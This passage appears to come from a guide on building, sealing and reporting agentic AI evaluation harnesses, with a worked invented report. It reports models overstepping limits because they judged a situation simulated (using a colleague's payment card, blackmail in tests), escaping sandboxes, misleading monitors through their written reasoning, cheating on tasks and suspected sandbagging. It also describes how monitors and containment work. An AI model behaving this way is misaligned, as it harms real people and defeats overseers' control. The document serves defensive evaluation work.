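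Suppose, for the sake of argument, that stated beliefs were accurate and did cause behaviour. An evaluator would still need to know how often the model will think its situation is real once people are using it. Let $b$ be the share of runs in which it thinks so, and let $r_{\text{real}}$ and $r_{\text{fake}}$ be its rates of misbehaviour under the two beliefs. The overall rate is then

$$r = b\,r_{\text{real}} + (1-b)\,r_{\text{fake}}.$$

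Adjusting a test result for how often the model believes the situation is real can raise or lower it. In the blackmail experiment, the model called the situation real in about a quarter of the runs where it gave a verdict, and the overall blackmail rate in those runs was about 19 per cent. If it believed the same scenario was real 99 per cent of the time in deployment, the rate would be about 55 per cent, roughly three times as high. An invented model shows the opposite effect. Suppose it attacks in 80 per cent of runs when it thinks the targets are fake and never when it thinks they are real. If it recognises a test as fake nine times out of ten, its attack rate in the test is 72 per cent. If it thought the targets were fake in only 1 per cent of real runs, its attack rate in deployment would be 0.8 per cent, 90 times lower.

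$r_{\text{real}}$ is the hard quantity to measure, because a simulation provides evidence about it only if the model believes the simulation is real. The evaluator has to judge from the model's words whether it does.

Making a simulation more convincing can change what agents say about it. *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026) put agents in charge of a simulated habitat. In early versions, the agents recognised the simulation from details such as sensor names and two readings with the same timestamp. After the team fixed these, reports from only 3 of 672 episodes contained words such as "simulation", and the agent did not claim to be in one in any of the three. The paper acknowledges that an agent may still not take the habitat to be real. An agent's failure to mention a simulation is weaker evidence of what it believes than a stated belief, and even stated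 beliefs are unreliable evidence.

An evaluator can use a simulation to make a model falsely believe that the stakes are real. But however good the simulation is, the evaluator can't observe how the model acts when it believes this correctly and with good reason, unless someone is exposed to the consequences. The difference may not matter if the model is easy to fool, but a model that checks certificates, response times and the behaviour of other users may need evidence that only a real system can supply before its belief is justified.

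Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation, mainly because models have said this while attacking real people. OpenAI has also found occasional statements of this kind in ordinary internal use. This is a good reason to take such results seriously, since a model that does harm whenever it thinks nothing is real will also do harm when it is wrong about that. But it doesn't justify using the rate of misbehaviour in simulations as a forecast for ordinary deployment, because none of these experiments measures how often a model there would mistake a real situation for a simulated one.

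### Did training teach models to assume a simulation?

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the training process strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. Many of the websites and applications in these tasks are mock-ups. Anthropic suggests that this may bias its models towards assuming they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure, an assumption that would nearly always have been correct during training.

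Anthropic found that in about 0.025 per cent of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model did something reckless, dishonest or destructive and reasoned that it was acceptable because the environment was simulated. In one episode, it bought a ticket with a colleague's payment card, reasoning that it was only in a sandbox. Most cases came from a group of computer-use tasks, some of which were faulty and couldn't be solved as intended. In a mock environment, an agent stuck on a broken task could, for instance, try guessing passwords without harming anyone. The 2026 incidents also involved an environment that seemed simulated and a target that the model couldn't reach or solve, but the people outside were real.

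But the evidence doesn't show that training rewarded the habit. In the relevant computer-use tasks, the rate fell from about 0.65 per cent early in Mythos 5's training to 0.14 per cent near the end. Opus 5 behaved better in most of the later tests, but its rate late in training was slightly higher, at 0.21 per cent.

A general bias towards assuming a simulation also fits poorly with some of Mythos 5's behaviour. Its copies, which hadn't read the prompt's false statement, judged most of the tool outputs to be real. In AISI's experiment, Mythos 5 carried on even when it said, when asked, that a real person would suffer, which an assumption that nothing is real can't explain.

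Järviniemi and colleagues propose a different hypothesis, that training favoured models which reach whatever conclusion lets them finish the task. In a mock environment the convenient conclusion is that nothing is real, while for Opus 4.7 it was that the organisers had given permission. This hypothesis explains more of the cases, though AISI had no access to the training data and describes its evidence as indirect. The two hypotheses are compatible, since pressure to complete tasks may have taught the model to reach convenient conclusions, and mock environments may have supplied one.

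Leaving certain tasks out of Mythos 5's training probably made matters worse. Anthropic had early versions of tasks that could not be completed legitimately, which rewarded a model only for accepting failure. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with these tasks and one without, and released the one without, which staff found much more usable. Anthropic now calls leaving the tasks out a mistake.

A later experiment started with a checkpoint from the middle of Mythos 5's training and continued training it on a wider set of such tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, the original checkpoint averaged 5.2, the version trained on the wider set averaged 2.8, and the released model averaged 4.1. This is the best causal evidence available on the effect of training, but it comes from 12 simulated scenarios. If the extra tasks also made the model better at recognising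 scenarios built to test its restraint, evaluation awareness may explain some of the improvement.

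## How should an evaluator build, check and report a harness?

An evaluator should settle what a test has to show before choosing any of its software, because a harness that suits one claim can spoil another. The work then goes in this order:

1. State the claim.
2. Choose a scaffold and an environment that fit it.
3. Confirm that the task can be solved.
4. Verify the isolation before each run.
5. Log the raw output, the parsed call, the executed call and the changed state separately.
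6. Read a sample of transcripts.
7. Repeat the test with a second harness.

No official document covers all seven steps. NAAIMES, an international network of government bodies, finished its first best-practice document in July 2026 (UK AISI, *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, 2026). The document excludes agentic evaluations, although many of its practices apply to them, and refers readers elsewhere for scaffold design and sandbox configuration (NAAIMES, 2026). One of its references is a guide to automated benchmarks from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI invited comments on a draft of that guide until 31 March 2026 (*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*).

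All of this is voluntary, and UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute does not seek to mandate requirements. The European Union's code of practice has more legal weight, since developers can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. But it sets only general aims for elicitation and realism, and leaves evaluators to decide how to build the harness. The most detailed advice comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, which have an interest in how their own models score.

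### The claim and the set-up

The claim "When asked to send the summary, the model tries to attach the client list in fewer than 5 per cent of runs" can be tested, while "The model is safe with email" is too vague. The testable claim also sets the counting rule and the denominator. An evaluator who sets these after the runs can choose among very different rates, as the disk-cleaning example showed.

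The first three rows of this table follow OpenAI's advice to outside evaluators. OpenAI does not settle the question for propensity, so the last row is based on the reasoning about deployment in earlier sections.

| Claim | Harness that fits | What the report has to justify |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do X | The strongest set-up a capable user would reasonably use | Why the set-up is a fair stand-in for that user |
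| Model A does X better than model B | The same tasks, scoring and budget, in one shared harness or a fixed set chosen in advance | What the shared harness leaves out |
| The safeguards withstand a certain kind of attacker | The strongest credible attack within that attacker's means | Who the attacker is and how much effort the test allowed |
| The model tends to do X | The prompts, tools and permissions of the deployment | Where the test differs from the deployment |

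Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) helps with the last row. It defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, including how severe the harm would be. A claim about propensity should therefore name the harm. A single "wrong attachment" rate would not distinguish mistakenly attaching a client list from mistakenly attaching last year's summary.

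OpenAI asks evaluators of its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline in Codex, which is reasonable because many people will use the models there. It also suggests Codex as a fixed harness for comparing coding agents from different companies. This is harder to justify, because evidence suggests that GPT models do better with Codex's patch format and many other models do worse. OpenAI's alternative, a fixed set of harnesses chosen in advance, is fairer.

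Whatever harness the evaluator chooses needs a version number. When METR expanded its task suite and moved to different evaluation software, it reported the change and retested models so that readers wouldn't mistake the effect of a new harness for an improvement in the models.

### Can the task be solved?

A broken task makes a capable model look weak. It can also lead an agent to go outside the limits set for it, as happened in several of the 2026 incidents. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to confirm that every cyber challenge is solvable in principle, and AISI is adding checks that the intended route to the solution works.

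A solution that worked on the designer's machine may fail in the finished sandbox, so it's safer to have a person or a script complete the task there, with the agent's own tools and time limit. If a second script that does nothing passes, the grader is broken. The target also has to stay up longer than the longest run.

A propensity test also needs a control in which the harmful-looking action is legitimate. In the email case, the operator asks the agent to send the client list to someone cleared to have it. If the agent can't do that, not leaking the list in the real test isn't evidence that it was being careful.

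Some propensity tests need an impossible task to show what the agent does when it gets stuck. The evaluator should run these tests on simulated systems and include a way for the agent to quit, after checking that it works.

### Is the environment sealed?

Anthropic learned from the July incidents that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. By default, its partners should now run cyber evaluations in a hardened sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model's own service. The keys for that service stay outside the sandbox. Partners should verify all this before every evaluation.

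Checking before every run is better still, and it takes little effort with a script that tries to reach the outside from inside the sandbox and cancels the run if it gets a response. This would probably have exposed the open connection in Irregular's environment on the first day.

Anthropic also wants partners to let the tested model look for weaknesses in the sandbox, first by studying the configuration and then by trying to get out. People should supervise this test closely and run it without an internet connection, ideally inside a second sandbox. The model has instructions to stop and report if it succeeds.

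A few clean attempts prove little. Suppose a model tries to escape 100 times and always fails. If the attempts are independent, that result is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a success rate of up to

$$1 - 0.05^{1/100} \approx 0.03.$$

An evaluation of 1,000 runs could then include about 30 escapes if the model tried as hard in every run. Most models won't, but this risk is why Anthropic recommends testing at length beforehand. In the red-teaming described in OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (2026), OpenAI's strongest models found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that were supposed to be separate. Runs that can exchange messages are also not statistically independent.

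Every prompt should state the targets, the permitted actions and the limits on network use. Anthropic wants these limits phrased as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than claims, such as "You do not have internet access". If someone has left the connection open, the claim is false, as it was in the July incidents, but the instruction still applies.

This wording limits what propensity tests can show. A model that stays offline after being told to has shown that it follows the instruction, which is weaker evidence about what it would do for a user who didn't think to give one. An evaluator who wants to test that case can leave the instruction out, but only if the internet is simulated.

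Instructions to a model cannot replace barriers that limit what it can do. The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments* (November 2026) warns against relying only on prompts or on safeguards built into the model. It recommends credentials that expire quickly and a tested emergency shutdown. In Anthropic's fourth incident the abort command was misconfigured, which suggests that evaluators should also test the agent's own way to end a run.

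The remaining layer is a monitor that checks the run as it happens. Anthropic's partners should give their monitor the scope of the exercise and access to the model's thinking, actions and network traffic. If the run goes out of scope, the monitor alerts a person and stops the run. Since Mythos 5's written reasoning misled one of Anthropic's monitors, adding a second monitor that receives only the actions would make sense.

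A monitor also changes the data. Anthropic's classifier blocks a flagged action before the tool call runs, so the log will contain an attempted action that was never executed. The evaluator should count the attempt. In a capability test, a run that the monitor ended is not a failure by the model, and the report should list such runs separately.

### Four records of every action

| Record | What to store | What a loss since the previous record points to |
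|---|---|---|
| Raw output | The model's full text, with the exact prompt it received | |
| Parsed call | The tool and arguments as the parser read them | A parser or format fault |
| Executed call | The call as the harness ran it, after any changes | A permission check, a monitor or a dropped connection |
| Changed state | The environment before and after the call | A mocked tool, a wrong target or an error in the environment |

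An evaluator needs records of both the model's text and the environment's state. The state alone can't distinguish a careful agent from one whose calls never parsed, and the text alone doesn't show whether any action took place. Comparing the state after each call, rather than only at the end, also catches actions that the agent later reverses. The logs should sit outside the sandbox, where the agent can't edit them.

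Outside evaluators of closed models often can't get the first record. OpenAI says it gives evaluators reasoning traces and other intermediate records when they need them to assess deception or evaluation awareness. It says METR and Apollo Research, another independent tester, have used this access since GPT-5. An evaluator without such access should say so in the report, because a count of zero calls then has two possible explanations.

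### Reading the transcripts

UK AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* (2025) points out that average pass rates can hide important detail. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reviewed 6,390 transcripts and found refusals and faults in tool use, both of which can be mistaken for lack of skill in a capability test.

A single transcript can run to dozens of pages, so people can read only a sample. If a fault affects a share $f$ of runs, the chance that $n$ randomly chosen transcripts include at least one case is

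$$1 - (1-f)^n.$$

An evaluator who reads 30 transcripts has a 79 per cent chance of seeing a fault that affects one run in 20, but only a 26 per cent chance of seeing one that affects one run in 100. The European code asks developers to include at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation in their reports to regulators. Five samples let a regulator see what the test looked like, but they're far too few to check it, since they would reveal even the more common fault only 23 per cent of the time.

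Finding rare faults requires a scanner, a program (often a language model with instructions) that searches every transcript for one feature. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes a joint paper with the British institute and other evaluators on how to build one. The paper covers preparing the logs, then designing and validating the scanner in repeated rounds.

Validation has to include transcripts that the scanner passed over. Suppose it flags 40 of 1,000 runs for cheating, and people confirm 30 of them. They then read 100 of the 960 unflagged runs at random and find 2 more cases. The estimated total is

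$$30 + 960 \times \frac{2}{100} \approx 49.$$

Checking only the flags would have given a total of 30. The new estimate is still rough, because finding 2 cases in 100 is compatible with a true total anywhere from about 32 to 98. Reading more would narrow that range. The grader also needs checking. In criteria for evaluations with simulated users, Anthropic recommends checking graders against human experts' labels, reporting how often they agree, and considering a different model for scoring from the one being tested.

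OpenAI lists five things to look for:

- reward hacking, where the agent gets credit through a shortcut;
- refusals that hide what the model can do;
- contamination, where the model already knows the answer or looks it up;
- broken tasks;
- sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance.

Evaluators shouldn't skip the first, because cheating is common. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

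Apollo's test of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI describes, shows that a score can leave out evidence needed to interpret it. Apollo led the model to understand that high scores might cause its developers to remove some of its knowledge or block its release. GPT-5.5 answered correctly anyway, but in 52 per cent of these samples its reasoning had at least moderate signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none in the comparison condition. The model may have no inclination to deliberately underperform, or it may have recognised the test, and someone reading only the answers would have no sign of the second possibility.

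### A second harness

An evaluator who tests a model in only one harness can't tell whether a result reflects the model's behaviour or a quirk of how that model and harness work together. A second harness should keep the same tasks, tools and grader, and change whatever most likely produced the result. In a propensity test, one of the two scaffolds should be the deployed product's.

If the results disagree, the evaluator should first go back to the four records. The evaluator shouldn't average the two numbers, because an average of results from a working harness and a broken one doesn't describe either harness.

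Running everything twice is expensive. AISI's open-source tool optstop can reduce the cost by continuing runs where estimates are uncertain and stopping them where estimates are precise or stable. Repeating a random subset of tasks is also much better than repeating none, and would have been enough to expose Kimi's one-turn attacks.

### How much of the real world to let in

An agent on the live internet meets strangers who reply to it and accounts that other agents have left behind. Few designers would think to script these encounters. But the strangers haven't agreed to take part, and some may be harmed.

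Since the summer, evaluators have moved towards containment. AISI now requires a justification each time internet access is allowed. It resumed most of its evaluations around the start of October, after making changes with support from the National Cyber Security Centre. Anthropic lets partners ask for an exception, which depends on whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of scope. OpenAI has built what it calls an offline world for training and evaluation.

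Several options lie between a mock and the open internet:

| Option | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded websites | Genuine pages, the same in every run | Pages nobody recorded, and any reply to what the agent submits |
| Offline copies of software and documentation | Most of what an agent needs to download | Whatever nobody thought to copy |
| A staging copy of a real service | The real software, with its errors and permissions | Real users, and the clutter that builds up around them |
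| Live pages, with every submission intercepted | Current content and genuine obstacles | The consequences of submitting, whose absence the agent may notice |
| Live access to a short list of sites | Real responses from those sites | Behaviour towards everyone else, while the listed sites remain exposed |
| Human approval of each outgoing action | Real systems, with a check before each effect | Speed, large samples and whatever would have followed a blocked action |

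Intercepting submissions isn't watertight, because on some badly built sites merely opening a page changes something.

Having a person approve each action suits short runs. Mythos 5's longest incident lasted nearly 1,900 actions. At 20 seconds per action, a reviewer would need more than ten hours to approve them all, and few people would still be reading carefully by the end.

For most propensity tests, containment sacrifices less evidence than it seems to. The main measure is the attempted action, which the harness can record before anything leaves the machine. The evaluator does lose the later course of the run and, if the model detects the simulation, some confidence that it would have acted the same way for real. These losses are serious, but they don't justify connecting a model with its safeguards off to people who know nothing about the test. Live access is easier to defend when the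 evaluator owns the systems at both ends of the connection. For evidence about behavior when the stakes are real, developers can monitor agents already doing ordinary work.

Removing traces of the evaluator from a sandbox can improve both containment and realism, because it protects the evaluator and takes away clues that the agent is in a test. When AISI ran the OpenClaw agent in a sandbox on its research platform, the agent worked out the institute's name, a human operator's identity and part of a timeline of the institute's research, despite some countermeasures.

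### An invented report

OpenAI wants reports to give the claim, the kind of tasks, the exact system tested, the budget, the elicitation methods and the validity checks, as far as security allows. A propensity report also needs the separate action counts. Below is an example of one for the office agent that has to email a quarterly summary to a consultant.

The claim is about how often the model tries to attach the confidential client list when the operator asked only for the summary. Version 2.3 of the harness ran the model 200 times in each of two scaffolds, the company's own product and a plain loop. Both used the same tools and a real mail server in a container with no outside connection. The isolation check passed before every run. Unlike a real office, the test had a nearly empty inbox and no colleagues, and every folder held the client list next to the summary.

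| | Product scaffold | Plain loop |
|---|---|---|
| Malformed calls, as a share of all calls | 0.4% | 7% |
| Control: agent sends the list to a cleared recipient when asked | 49 of 50 | 33 of 50 |
| Attempted: readable call with the list attached | 24 | 10 |
| Unreadable call with the list attached | 0 | 9 |
| Executed | 18 | 10 |
| Effective: list reached the consultant's mailbox | 17 | 9 |
| Only the summary sent | 170 | 125 |
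| No attempt to email anyone | 6 | 56 |

Only the product scaffold has a permission check, which stopped 6 of the 24 attempts. Each scaffold sent one email to a misspelled address.

The attempt rate is 12 per cent in the product scaffold (95 per cent interval 8 to 17) and 5 per cent in the plain loop (3 to 9). In the control, the plain loop failed to send a legitimate email a third of the time, so something is wrong with the loop or its parser, and the lower attempt rate is not good evidence that the loop makes the model more careful. If we count the 9 unreadable calls as attempts and leave out the runs with no attempted email, the rates are similar, at 12.4 per cent (24 out of 194) for the product scaffold and 13.2 per cent (19 out of 144) for the plain loop.

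That adjustment assumes that the 56 silent runs would have turned out like the rest. It would be better to read some of them, repair the fault and run the plain loop again. Until then, the report should base its estimate on the product scaffold alone:

> When asked to email a summary from a folder that also held a confidential client list, the model in the product scaffold tried to attach the list in 12 per cent of runs (95 per cent interval 8 to 17). A permission check stopped a quarter of these attempts. The plain loop had a format fault, so its lower count is not evidence of a lower tendency.

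The report shouldn't say that the model leaks client lists in 12 per cent of office tasks. A company that rarely keeps such a list beside its summaries would probably see far fewer attempts, and an evaluator can't estimate how many fewer from these runs.
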